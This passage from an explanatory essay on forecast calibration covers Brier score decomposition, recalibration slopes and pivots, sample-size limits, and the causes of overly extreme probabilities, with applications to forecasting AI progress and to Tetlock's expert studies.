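| Calibration error | (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination | (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 | (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 | 0.09 |
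| Uncertainty | | | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Ruth's score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. The uncertainty, 0.25, is the score she would get by always giving the base rate. Her discrimination, or ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, lowers this score by 0.09, and her calibration error raises it by 0.01. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecaster's discrimination should exceed her calibration error, and Ruth's does by a wide margin. Ignoring her forecasts because she was "overconfident" would discard useful information.

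Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score (one for which honesty is the only way to get the best expected score) splits in the same way. Ruth's logarithmic score of 0.5448 splits into 0.0444 − 0.1927 + 0.6931. Her miscalibration cancels 23% of the benefit of her discrimination under this score, compared with 11% under the Brier score.

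Murphy's formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. With ordinary bins, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), it exactly describes a simplified record in which the bin's average replaces each forecast. Very narrow bins don't solve the problem. If every forecast is different and gets its own bin, each bin contains one event, which either happened or didn't. Discrimination then equals the uncertainty, its highest possible value, and the calibration error equals the entire Brier score, so even a superb forecaster would appear badly calibrated.

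Small groups of questions also make calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated, because chance moves the observed frequency away from the stated probability and the formula squares the gap. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with Ruth's fifty questions at each level would have an expected calibration error of 0.0018. With five questions at each level, it would be 0.018, which is higher than Ruth's actual error.

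The calibration error has another limitation that matters more here. Squaring the gap removes its sign, so very different faults can produce the same number. Each of these forecasters gave 10% to half of the events and 90% to the other half:

| Forecaster | Events at 10% that happened | Events at 90% that happened | Calibration error | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 80% | 0.01 | Extremity bias |
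| Sam | 0% | 100% | 0.01 | Compression |
| Tess | 20% | 100% | 0.01 | Directional error |

Ruth should move her probabilities towards 50%, Sam should move his away from 50%, and Tess should raise all of hers. None of them could learn which correction to make from a headline such as "experts had a calibration error of 0.01".

### The recalibration slope and intercept

The linear log-odds model does distinguish these patterns. It fits a straight line:

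log odds of the event happening = *a* + *b* × stated log odds,

where *b* is the slope and *a* is the intercept. Ruth's stated log odds were −2.20 and 2.20, and the observed log odds were −1.39 and 1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 2.20, or about 0.63, and the intercept is 0. Someone using her forecasts should treat a stated 90% as 80%.

Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write the same correction in terms of probabilities. A stated *p* becomes δ*p*ᵇ / (δ*p*ᵇ + (1 − *p*)ᵇ), where δ is *e* to the power *a*. With Ruth's slope and intercept it gives these values:

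| Ruth says | Read it as |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 98.7% |

Only the 90% row is based on evidence, because Ruth never gave any of the other probabilities. A straight line through two points always fits perfectly, so we can't tell from her record whether a straight line is the right shape. By symmetry, the model would turn a stated 1% into about 5%, and anyone who applied this to forecasts of catastrophe would be relying on the untested assumption that the line is straight.

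When forecasters use many different probabilities, analysts fit the line by logistic regression, which finds the slope and intercept that make the actual outcomes most probable. Every forecast enters at its own value, so analysts don't need to group forecasts into bins. *BRcal* (2024) describes an R package that does the fitting. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so analysts have to drop them or change them slightly. Forecasts near 0% or 100% also need care because a tiny difference in probability there is a large difference in log odds. For this reason, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, left out market prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents on the dollar. That is sensible, but the fitted slope is then not evidence about forecasts outside that range, such as 1%.

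The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.41 to 0.85 for Ruth's slope and about −0.49 to 0.49 for her intercept. The interval for the slope is entirely below 1, so her forecasts seem too extreme. A standard likelihood-ratio test comparing the fitted line with a calibrated forecaster's line (slope 1, intercept 0) supports this, with a *p*-value of 0.012.

Guthrie and Franck use a Bayesian test that gives Ruth a much more favourable result. It compares the same two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, and penalises the fitted line for having two adjustable numbers. For Ruth's record, their formula gives a 54% probability that she is calibrated. If the intercept is fixed at 0 and only the slope can vary, a version of the model that Han and Budescu describe in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, the probability falls to about 11%. Three reasonable analyses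 of the same hundred answers therefore range from "clearly miscalibrated" to "slightly more likely calibrated than not", so her case is borderline even though she had twice as many surprises as she expected.

Even large data sets can leave the right spread of probabilities uncertain. When Guthrie and Franck recalibrated forecasts of home wins in professional ice hockey, lowering the required probability that the forecasts were calibrated from 99% to 95% widened the range of acceptable forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%.

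Some slopes are low enough to leave much less doubt that the judgements are too extreme. Hegeman and colleagues asked 300 novices to judge how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. At the start, the slopes averaged about 0.28 and the intercepts were close to 0, so when novices answered 90%, the true frequency was roughly 65%. One group then practised with a cautious AI system that displayed its own probabilities. On a later test without the AI, that group's average slope was about 0.55 and its calibration error had fallen from about 0.06 to 0.04. Its discrimination didn't clearly improve more than that of the other groups. These novices had mostly learned to be less certain overall, without learning which images they should be more certain about.

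### Mistaking one fault for the other

Now suppose Ruth had made only her fifty forecasts of 10%, and ten of the events happened. A slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0 would explain this result, and so would a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.81. She might be too extreme in general, or she might underestimate this kind of event by a constant amount on the log-odds scale. Both explanations fit perfectly, and more forecasts of 10% would not distinguish them.

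The explanations come apart when she gives other probabilities:

| If Ruth says... | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.63, intercept 0 | 8% happen | 20% happen | 50% happen | 80% happen |
| Slope 1, intercept 0.81 | 4% happen | 20% happen | 69% happen | 95% happen |

Forecasts above 50% are particularly useful for distinguishing extremity bias from directional error, because the two imply opposite corrections. Extremity bias would make the forecaster's 90% too high, while directional error would make it too low. Forecasts of 2% help less, because telling an event rate of 8% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 260 independent questions.

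This is a serious difficulty for research on AI, where many questions concern milestones and incidents that forecasters think unlikely. If these events happen more often than the forecasts implied, critics may call the forecasters overconfident, although the same evidence also fits an underestimate of AI progress. Asking each question at several thresholds is a good remedy, because the lowest thresholds should draw forecasts above 50%.

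Reversing the existing questions does not distinguish the two explanations. A 10% forecast on "Will an AI system pass this test by 2027?" becomes a 90% forecast on "Will every AI system fail this test until 2027?" If 20% of the original events happen, 80% of the reversed events do. Both explanations predict exactly this, because reversing a question changes the sign of the intercept but not the slope. Scores can't distinguish them either because, as MacKay notes, inserting a "not" into the question doesn't change the Brier or logarithmic score.

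Mixed wording can make a forecaster look too extreme when she isn't. Suppose her only fault is that she underestimates AI progress. Half of her questions are about whether AI will pass some test. She gives these events a 10% chance, and 20% happen. The other half are about whether some test will remain unpassed. She gives these 90%, and 80% happen. Her pooled record is identical to Ruth's, with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0. An analyst can avoid this mistake by rewriting every question so that "yes" means faster progress before fitting the line. All of her forecasts then become 10% forecasts, and the analyst can see that the record doesn't show whether she underestimates progress or is too extreme.

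### Choosing the pivot

An intercept *a* of 0 means that forecasts of 50% need no correction, so the model measures extremity from 50% by default. But the probability that needs no correction may not be 50%. If the slope *b* is not 1, the log odds of that probability equal *a* / (1 − *b*).

Imagine a rain forecaster in a region where it rains on 20% of days. Her forecasts scatter too widely around 20%, with the same slope as Ruth's. To pull them all towards 20%, the line needs an intercept of about −0.51. An analyst who looked only at the intercept would accuse her of overpredicting rain, although her forecasts have no lean in either direction from the base rate. The clearer way to write the correction is

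corrected log odds = pivot log odds + *b* × (stated log odds − pivot log odds).

The choice of pivot makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 5% chance, and her slope is known to be 0.63. Correcting her forecast towards 50% raises it to 13.5%, while correcting it towards a base rate of 1% lowers it to 2.8%. So two people can agree on how extreme a forecaster is and still disagree about whether the true risk is higher or lower than she says.

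The same formula with a slope above 1 extremizes a forecast that is too cautious. In Satopää and Ungar's rain example, from *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, a slope of 1.5 turns the average forecast of 30% into 22% if the pivot is 50%, and into 36% if the pivot is the base rate of 20%. Their preference for the base rate is convincing here, because a forecaster with no information about tomorrow would say 20%. The average is 30% because forecasters have seen signs of rain, and if they have seen different signs, their combined evidence supports a forecast above 30%.

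In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2022) propose estimating the pivot from the forecasters themselves when an event has no recorded base rate. They assume that all forecasters start from the same prior, the probability they would give before receiving any private information. If that prior is 70% and the average forecast is 60%, the private information points towards "no", but extremizing away from 50% would push the forecast towards "yes".

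Peker and Wilkening find the prior by asking each person for her own forecast and her guess at the average of everyone else's. Someone whose private information has raised her forecast will expect the others' average to be lower than her own, and someone whose information has lowered it will expect the reverse. A person with no private information has no reason to expect a difference. The method therefore fits a line through the answers and takes the prior to be the point where a person's own forecast equals her guess about the others. For example, if people who forecast 60% expect the others to average 32%, and people who forecast 10% expect 17%, the estimated prior is 20%.

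Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 910 tasks about scientific statements, state capitals, art prices and American football, and reported that it was better calibrated than several alternatives. The paper is preliminary, and all of these tasks have known answers. For an AI catastrophe, the method could at best recover the starting point that forecasters share, which could be badly wrong.

For questions with *C* categories, Han and Budescu use 1/*C* as the pivot, reasoning that someone with no information would give each category an equal probability. A 40% forecast is therefore below the pivot on a yes-or-no question (50%) but above it on a question with three scenarios (about 33%). Unfortunately, this lets the organiser move the pivot just by splitting one scenario into two.

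### How many questions it takes

MacKay calculates how many questions it takes to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster knows this while another is always off by ten percentage points. The second forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better Brier score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also compares two forecasters directly. If their probabilities typically differ by ten points, their average scores over 100 questions need to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky. The LessWrong post *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports simulations in which a significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less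 than half of the time, even with 100 questions.

Testing forecasts of rare events takes far more questions. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 1% chance, and a critic thinks the true figure is 3%. With 100 independent questions, the forecaster expects one event and the critic expects three. If two happen, the result is almost equally likely under either view. With 300 questions, they expect three and nine, and seven is a reasonable dividing line. Seven or more events would happen about 3% of the time if the forecaster is right, and about 80% if the critic is. Few forecasting projects have asked 300 questions about events this unlikely, and telling 0.1% from 0.3% would take about 3,000.

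All of these figures assume independent questions. If one unexpected development changes the answers to many questions, each answer adds less information. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effective number of observations, in a study of repeated answers from language models:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between each pair. The formula works just as well for forecasting questions whose surprises are equally correlated. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits it to 100, so no number of such questions could match the 300 independent ones needed to tell 1% from 3%.

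Even a small correlation also weakens the evidence that Ruth's forecasts are too extreme. If the surprises within each group of fifty have a correlation of 0.05, and the two groups are independent of each other, each group provides about as much information as 14 independent questions. The confidence interval for her slope then runs from about 0.2 to just over 1, so she might not be too extreme.

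Large data sets can be especially misleading in this respect. Le's data include 4.9 million trades in political markets on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events. Thousands of those trades may concern a single election and so share its result. To allow for this, Le redraws whole events at random, keeping all the trades on an event together, and recalculates the slopes each time. The political markets covered only 850 events. Across the data, this kind of calculation gives standard errors around 50 times as large as treating each trade as independent, which is like having one observation for every 2,500 trades.

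Most forecasting questions about AI from one period may depend on the same few developments, such as how fast the leading models improve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a forecaster's results over one period may come from a few correct guesses, and recommends testing on several separate periods. Testing AI forecasters on live questions therefore requires waiting for those periods to pass.

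## Finding out why probabilities are too extreme

Ruth's 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time, which gave her a recalibration slope of 0.63. Unless this was bad luck, her probabilities are too far from 50%. The remedy depends on the cause. If her answers vary at random, she can fix much of the problem by answering twice and taking the average. If she holds her beliefs too firmly, averaging won't help. If she exaggerated to win a prize, her beliefs may be fine and the organisers should change the prize.

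### Random error

Random errors can make a forecaster's probabilities too extreme even if she has no tendency to exaggerate. Suppose that on each question she states the log odds that the evidence supports plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. If the supported log odds have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across her questions, and her errors have a variance of 0.5, then her stated log odds have a variance of 1.5. The best guess at what the evidence supports is therefore 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the log odds she states. A stated 90% has log odds of 2.20, and two-thirds of that is about 1.46. After allowing for the remaining uncertainty about what the evidence supports, about 80% of her 90% forecasts come true. Her slope is about 0.63, the same as Ruth's.

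Errors that cancel out can still lower the slope. When she writes 90%, an error of typical size could have raised the probability from 82% or lowered it from 95%. On the log-odds scale, events near 82% are about 22 times as common in this example as events near 95%, so most of her 90% forecasts are lower probabilities that an error pushed up.

If the same answers are sorted by the probability the evidence supported, she looks slightly underconfident. When the evidence supports 90%, an error of typical size takes her up to 95% or down to 82%, and her answers average about 88%, because errors have less room near the end of the scale. Psychologists who sorted judgements by the true probability had generally found people too cautious, while those who sorted by the stated probability had found them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reconciled these findings in *Simultaneous Overconfidence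 and Underconfidence* by showing that random error can produce both from one set of answers.

Asking the same questions twice reveals random error. If Ruth answers them again a few weeks later, with no new evidence and no memory of her first answers, her random errors will change but her settled views will not. In the example above, her two sets of log odds would have a correlation of 0.67, close to the slope. Dividing this correlation by the slope gives roughly the factor by which her settled views are stretched away from 50%. A result near 1 means that random error is enough to explain the low slope. If the correlation were 0.95 and the slope still 0.63, the result would be 1.5, so her settled views would be about one and a half times as far from 50%, in log odds, as they should be.

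A second check is to average each person's two answers. This halves the error variance, which would raise the slope in the example from 0.63 to about 0.77, but it does not reduce exaggeration that is present in both answers. Both checks are imperfect because people remember their earlier answers, which makes the errors look too small, and news between the two rounds makes them look too large.

Random error spreads forecasts around the middle of the questions' probabilities, and that middle needn't be 50%. If a list of unlikely events were centred on about 5%, with the same variances as before, a stated 20% would correspond to about 14%, and a stated 1% to about 2%. So on questions about rare events, random error alone can make the higher forecasts too high and the lower ones too low.

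In a laboratory, researchers can have people make the same kind of judgement thousands of times. *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2021) analyses an experiment in which 11 people watched a computer draw red and green rings from a virtual box and repeatedly estimated the chance of drawing a green one. The contents of the box occasionally changed without warning. Each person gave 10,000 estimates, which Khaw and colleagues compared with those of an ideal observer who had seen the same rings.

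The estimates looked almost unbiased when everyone's answers were pooled, because some people were consistently too extreme, others were consistently too cautious, and the two groups cancelled out. Giving each person a separate slope reduced the estimated variance of the random error by nearly a quarter, so some of what had looked like noise was stable differences between people. A panel's overall slope can therefore be near 1 even if hardly anyone on the panel is calibrated, and disagreement among its members is a poor measure of how much random error each member makes.

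### Bias, information and noise

Few forecasters will answer a whole tournament twice. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, which estimates noise from ordinary forecasts. The paper introduces the model with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads.

A forecaster who knows only that a fair coin will be flipped twice should give a 25% chance of two heads. If she learns the result of the first flip, she should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts now vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is information. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one. He also says 0% or 50%, but his variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome. A third forecaster wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time,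 so she says 36% instead of 25%. This is bias, which in the BIN model means directional error.

The full model imagines that every event has a hidden total, *Z*\*, which adds up all the signals for and against it. The event happens if the total is above zero. The forecaster has her own reading of the signals, *Z*, and the model defines three quantities:

- bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z*\*
- information (γ) = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*
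- noise = variance of *Z* − γ

Satopää and colleagues set the variance of *Z*\* to 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience). The forecaster's stated probability is Φ(*Z* / √(1 − γ)), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability.

The model's most important assumption, built into that formula, is that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew that her impressions were noisy would move her forecasts towards the base rate, and her record would then look exactly like that of someone with less information and no noise. The model also assumes that the hidden quantities follow bell curves, that members of a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent and share one base rate.

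Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They first rewrote every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Thirty days before the questions resolved, people who had taken a short course in probability differed from untrained people in only one respect:

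| | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Trained individuals | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Both groups expected too much change. The course was meant to correct biases such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect, but it seems to have worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues conclude more broadly that eliminating noise would improve Brier scores about twice as much as eliminating bias.

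These results are weaker evidence against overconfidence than they appear, because the model counts overconfidence as noise, as Satopää and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the base rate is 50% and a forecaster has an information level of 0.4 and no randomness, but always exaggerates, placing every forecast one and a half times as far from 50% on the bell-curve scale as she should. Under the model's equations, her record is identical to that of a forecaster who doesn't systematically exaggerate but has information of 0.53 and noise of 0.17. So the course may have corrected overconfidence, as its designers intended, and the model would still have shown a fall in noise. The BIN model is good at separating directional error from everything that spreads forecasts too widely, but distinguishing random error from consistent exaggeration still requires repeated judgements.

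A pilot experiment provides some direct support for the model's three categories. People predicted how computer players would behave in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. One group saw about twice as many earlier rounds, another saw three moves flipped at random, and a third saw cooperative moves changed to betrayals but not the reverse. The model's estimates tracked these changes in information, noise and bias.

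For AI questions, the model's most worrying assumption is that the questions are independent of one another. The tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to the Syrian civil war, and people's forecasts on one question had an average correlation of only 0.12 with their forecasts on another. Satopää and colleagues warn that the events in a field such as macroeconomics may all depend on one underlying process. Questions about AI progress seem much closer to that case, so if a panel made a single mistake about the speed of progress, the model could estimate a large bias with far more certainty than is justified.

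### Overconfidence

After allowing for random error, people still have a stable tendency to give probabilities that are too extreme. One possible cause is overconfidence in the beliefs themselves. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, proposed that this overconfidence arises because people attend too much to the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) and too little to its weight (how reliable it is).

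Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. After four heads in five flips, the probability that the coin favours heads is 77%. After 19 heads in 33 flips, it is 88%. The longer series is better evidence, even though only 58% of its flips were heads, compared with 80% in the shorter one. Someone who judges by the share of heads will be more confident after the shorter series, and probably too confident.

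If this mechanism is at work, probabilities should be too extreme where the evidence is striking but thin, and too cautious where it is plentiful but unimpressive. This pattern is a more specific sign than a low slope, and random error would not produce it, because random error does not depend on the kind of evidence. For AI, one startling demonstration of a new system is striking but thin evidence, while a long series of small improvements on many benchmarks is plentiful but unimpressive. An organiser could test for the pattern by giving random halves of a panel different evidence packs and comparing how far their forecasts move. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments of this type in laboratory markets, where strength and weight affected trading and prices as well as confidence.

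Another explanation is that people mostly recall evidence for the answer they already favour. If so, asking them to think of ways the event could turn out differently should make their probabilities less extreme, and Tannenbaum and colleagues describe this as an established technique for reducing overconfidence. The technique is also useful for diagnosis, because if a forecaster's slope improves after she lists reasons against her view, at least part of the problem was in what she believed.

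Psychologists disagree about whether random error is an alternative to overconfidence or a form of it. Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence as random error seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some merit. A forecaster who knew how unsteady her judgement was would move her answers towards the base rate, so if she doesn't, she is in a sense trusting her impressions too much. But the distinction is worth keeping because unsteady forecasters need to average several judgements, while those with settled, exaggerated views need to change their minds.

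### Treating a question as knowable

Psychologists distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing a fact, such as which of two oceans is larger, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, such as how a die will land. Most real questions involve both. Tannenbaum and colleagues argue that people who see a question as knowable give more extreme probabilities from the same evidence, because they think the evidence is a better guide to the answer.

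In their first study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 games in the opening round of a 2015 tournament. They could see each team's official ranking, so they had a common measure of strength. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far each game's result was knowable and how far it was down to chance. Probabilities were 3.7 percentage points farther from 50% for each extra point towards "knowable". In the quarter of cases rated most knowable, 16% of answers were exactly 0% or 100%, compared with almost none in the quarter rated least knowable.

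A second study asked 205 people about 12 subjects. Their answers were on average 36 percentage points away from 50% for the size of two oceans, but only 10 points away for a football match between Italy and Germany. Across the 12 subjects, the correlation between average knowability and extremity was 0.91. The ocean question may simply have been easier, so participants also rated the relative strength of the two options, such as how strong each football team was. Probabilities responded about four times as sharply to a given difference in strength for the most knowable subject as for the least.

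Some of this extremity is justified. In the third study, 199 people compared the temperatures of pairs of American cities, either averaged over the previous year or on one arbitrary day. Their answers were rightly more extreme for the yearly average (30 points from 50%, compared with 25 for the single day), because a city that is warmer over the year is sometimes colder on a given day.

The fourth study is the best test of cause and effect because everyone answered the same final question. First, 100 students guessed whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. Half were told to look for a pattern, and half were told that the order was random. Then they all gave probabilities about the weather in various cities. Students told to look for a pattern gave more extreme answers, 21 points from 50% compared with 18 for the others. This difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak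 evidence because it was only 1.8 times its standard error and the two groups gave nearly equal ratings of how knowable the weather was.

Seeing a question as knowable did not help people pick the right side more often in any of the three studies where the researchers could check. It was associated with worse calibration and better discrimination:

| Study | Calibration error, least knowable quarter | Calibration error, most knowable quarter | Discrimination, least knowable quarter | Discrimination, most knowable quarter |
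|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Twelve subjects | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| Weather | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.042 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that the two effects roughly cancelled, since Brier scores did not differ reliably. But the components reported for the most knowable quarter in the basketball study add up to its Brier score of 0.214 only if the uncertainty term is 0.276, and that term can't exceed 0.25. The analysis probably gave each answer the average score of everyone's answers in the same ten-point bin. If so, people who answered 95% earned a high discrimination score for using an outer bin, whether or not their own answers there were accurate. The finding that people were more extreme without being right more often is more reliable.

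To test for this cause, an organiser can describe the same event to one group on its own and to another as one of a series, as in the Bulls and Pistons question. If the second group's slope is closer to 1, the first group was probably treating chance as something it could know. This cause is also a reason not to apply quiz results to forecasts. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, cited by Tannenbaum and colleagues, people claimed complete certainty in 25% of their trivia answers but only 1.3% of their answers about basketball games.

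### Habits of answering, and prizes

Two people who both think something is "very likely" may give it different probabilities, such as 80% and 95%. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the probability course reduced noise partly by helping people turn such hunches into numbers, since 90% implies odds of 9 to 1 and 95% implies 19 to 1. If someone consistently chooses numbers that are too extreme for her beliefs, we can't distinguish this from overconfidence by asking her repeated questions.

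A forecaster's choices between bets can show whether her written probabilities match her beliefs. If Ruth has written 97% for an event, a researcher can offer her either a ticket that pays £10 if the event happens or one that pays £10 with a known chance of 90%. If she prefers the second ticket, she believes the event is less than 90% likely, despite what she wrote. The researcher can estimate her belief by varying the known chance until she has no preference. If beliefs estimated this way are calibrated but her written probabilities are too extreme, the fault is in how she answers. Someone with this habit should show it across subjects, so if she writes 97% too often about AI, she will probably do so about elections too.

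If forecasts are too extreme because of prizes for rank, their extremity changes with the reward. The geopolitical tournament may be an example. Superforecasters there usually had less bias than ordinary trained teams, but around ten days before questions closed they briefly had more, as their average forecasts fell below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying too hard to win. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% improves her Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.000025 if it doesn't happen. The gain is tiny, but she gets it on nearly every such question, and she may come first if none of the unlikely events happens.

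Satopää and colleagues can't rule out other explanations for the superforecasters' behaviour. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to either compete for a prize based on rank or be paid according to their own score, or it would ask everyone for a second, confidential forecast that cannot affect their ranking. One cause can also look like another. Most of those events were unlikely, so pushing probabilities outwards meant pushing them down, and the BIN model recorded this as bias.

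### Hard questions and hand-picked ones

Psychologists have often reported that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. On two-option quizzes, where confidence runs from 50% to 100%, they measure overconfidence as a person's average confidence minus the share of questions she gets right. Overconfidence tends to turn into underconfidence once people get more than about 75% right. If difficulty itself makes people overconfident, forecasts about AI should be badly overconfident.

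Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that most of the effect is an artefact. One reason is that the confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%. Someone who is purely guessing gets half the questions right and should always say 50%, so she can only err upwards, while someone who gets everything right should always say 100% and can only err downwards.

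The calculation itself can also make overconfidence appear to rise with difficulty, because the share of correct answers is both the measure of difficulty and part of the overconfidence score. Juslin and colleagues imagine four cases in which confidence and the long-run share correct are both 75%. By luck, the observed share correct is 80% in two cases and 70% in the other two. The first two look underconfident by five points and the others overconfident by five. Difficulty then appears to predict overconfidence perfectly, even though all four cases are well calibrated. Using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence fixes this.

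In 17 data sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence originally rose by 6.3 points for every ten-point fall in the share of correct answers. After corrections for both problems, it rose by 2 points, give or take 2.7, so the real effect could be zero or nearly 5 points. Juslin and colleagues urge caution because each correction rests on assumptions and any mistakes add up.

Their other argument is that quiz writers like to ask about surprising facts, where sensible reasoning gives the wrong answer. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared 95 samples of ordinary quiz questions with 35 samples of questions that researchers had drawn at random from a defined set, such as all countries.

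| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked questions | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Randomly drawn questions | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

Griffin and Tversky had objected that the randomly drawn questions in earlier comparisons of this kind were easier. Juslin and colleagues responded by matching samples in which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 points for the hand-picked questions and 5 points for the random ones, so selection matters even at equal difficulty, but random selection doesn't remove all overconfidence. Harvey had likewise concluded that some remains when researchers choose questions representatively. Part of it could come from the ends of the scale. This evidence suggests that the choice of questions has a large effect and that difficulty has at most a modest effect of its own.

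Tannenbaum and colleagues found that seeing a question as knowable improved accuracy on easy questions and harmed it on hard ones. But they too measured difficulty by how many of those same answers were correct, so extreme answers on the "hard" questions were bound to score badly.

This matters for AI because people write forecasting questions about milestones that seem surprising, contested or newly urgent, rather than drawing them at random. A fairer test would draw questions at random from someone else's list, such as every benchmark in a public database. Analysts should also decide which questions count as hard before they know the outcomes. If they look back over a year and study "the surprises", they are selecting the questions that forecasters got wrong, and would find overconfidence even in a perfectly calibrated record.

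### Matching the pattern to a cause

Directional error and justified extremity are worth ruling out before blaming any of these causes. Directional error can look like extremity bias unless "yes" means faster progress on every question. Extreme probabilities can also be justified by what the forecaster knows. In the coin game, someone who has seen both flips gives only probabilities of 0% or 100% and is always right.

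Several causes can operate at once, so the checks below are better for estimating how much each contributes than for identifying a single cause.

| Pattern in the record | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slope below 1 and about equal to the correlation between repeated answers | Random error | Average each person's repeated answers and see whether the slope rises |
| Slope well below the repeat correlation, worst where evidence is striking but thin | Overconfidence | Vary the strength and weight of the evidence separately, or ask for reasons against |
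| Extreme answers about single events, milder ones about the same events in a series | Treating chance as knowable | Give random halves of the panel the two descriptions |
| Written probabilities more extreme than the person's choices between tickets, on every subject | Habit of answering | Compare written answers with choices |
| Extremity that grows when rank is at stake | Prizes | Change the reward at random, or ask for a confidential forecast |
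| Slope below 1 on hand-picked questions but near 1 on randomly drawn ones | Selection of questions | Draw questions by lot from a list fixed in advance |
| Intercept far from 0 and slope near 1, once "yes" always means faster progress | Directional error | Ask about low thresholds as well as high ones |
| Many forecasts near 0% or 100%, with slope near 1 and intercept near 0 | Good information (justified extremity) | Test on new questions, and leave the forecasts alone if the result holds |

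## How extreme individual forecasters are in tournaments

Tournament studies usually measure overconfidence as quiz studies do, by the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The outcome a forecaster thought most likely counts as her answer. If she always puts 90% on one outcome and is right 80% of the time, her gap is ten percentage points. This gap is called overconfidence, but random error or prizes based on rank could produce it just as well as beliefs that are too firm.

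### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked them for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country becoming freer, becoming less free or staying about the same. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their specialities.

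Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the gap between experts' confidence and their accuracy averaged 12 points. It was over 20 points for long-term forecasts within an expert's own field, and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. These two groups of forecasts differ in both time horizon and expertise, so the figures don't show how much each contributes. However, specialists were no more accurate than people forecasting outside their field, which suggests that their knowledge made them more confident but not more accurate.

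Tetlock also sorted the experts by thinking style into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain a great deal through one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and are more willing to doubt each of them. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and were worse calibrated, and those making long-term forecasts about their own subject had the worst records. Thinking style may not be the cause, however. Moore and colleagues point out that experts who appear in the media or sell books have more to gain from bold claims, and television producers probably prefer guests with one big idea.

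An AI specialist who gives a probability for 2050 is much like Tetlock's worst-calibrated group, experts making long-range forecasts in their own field. This is a reason to worry about such forecasts, but it doesn't justify subtracting 20 points from them. Tetlock's experts also had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and little prompt feedback, which raised the question of whether people would do better with all three.

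### Half a million geopolitical forecasts

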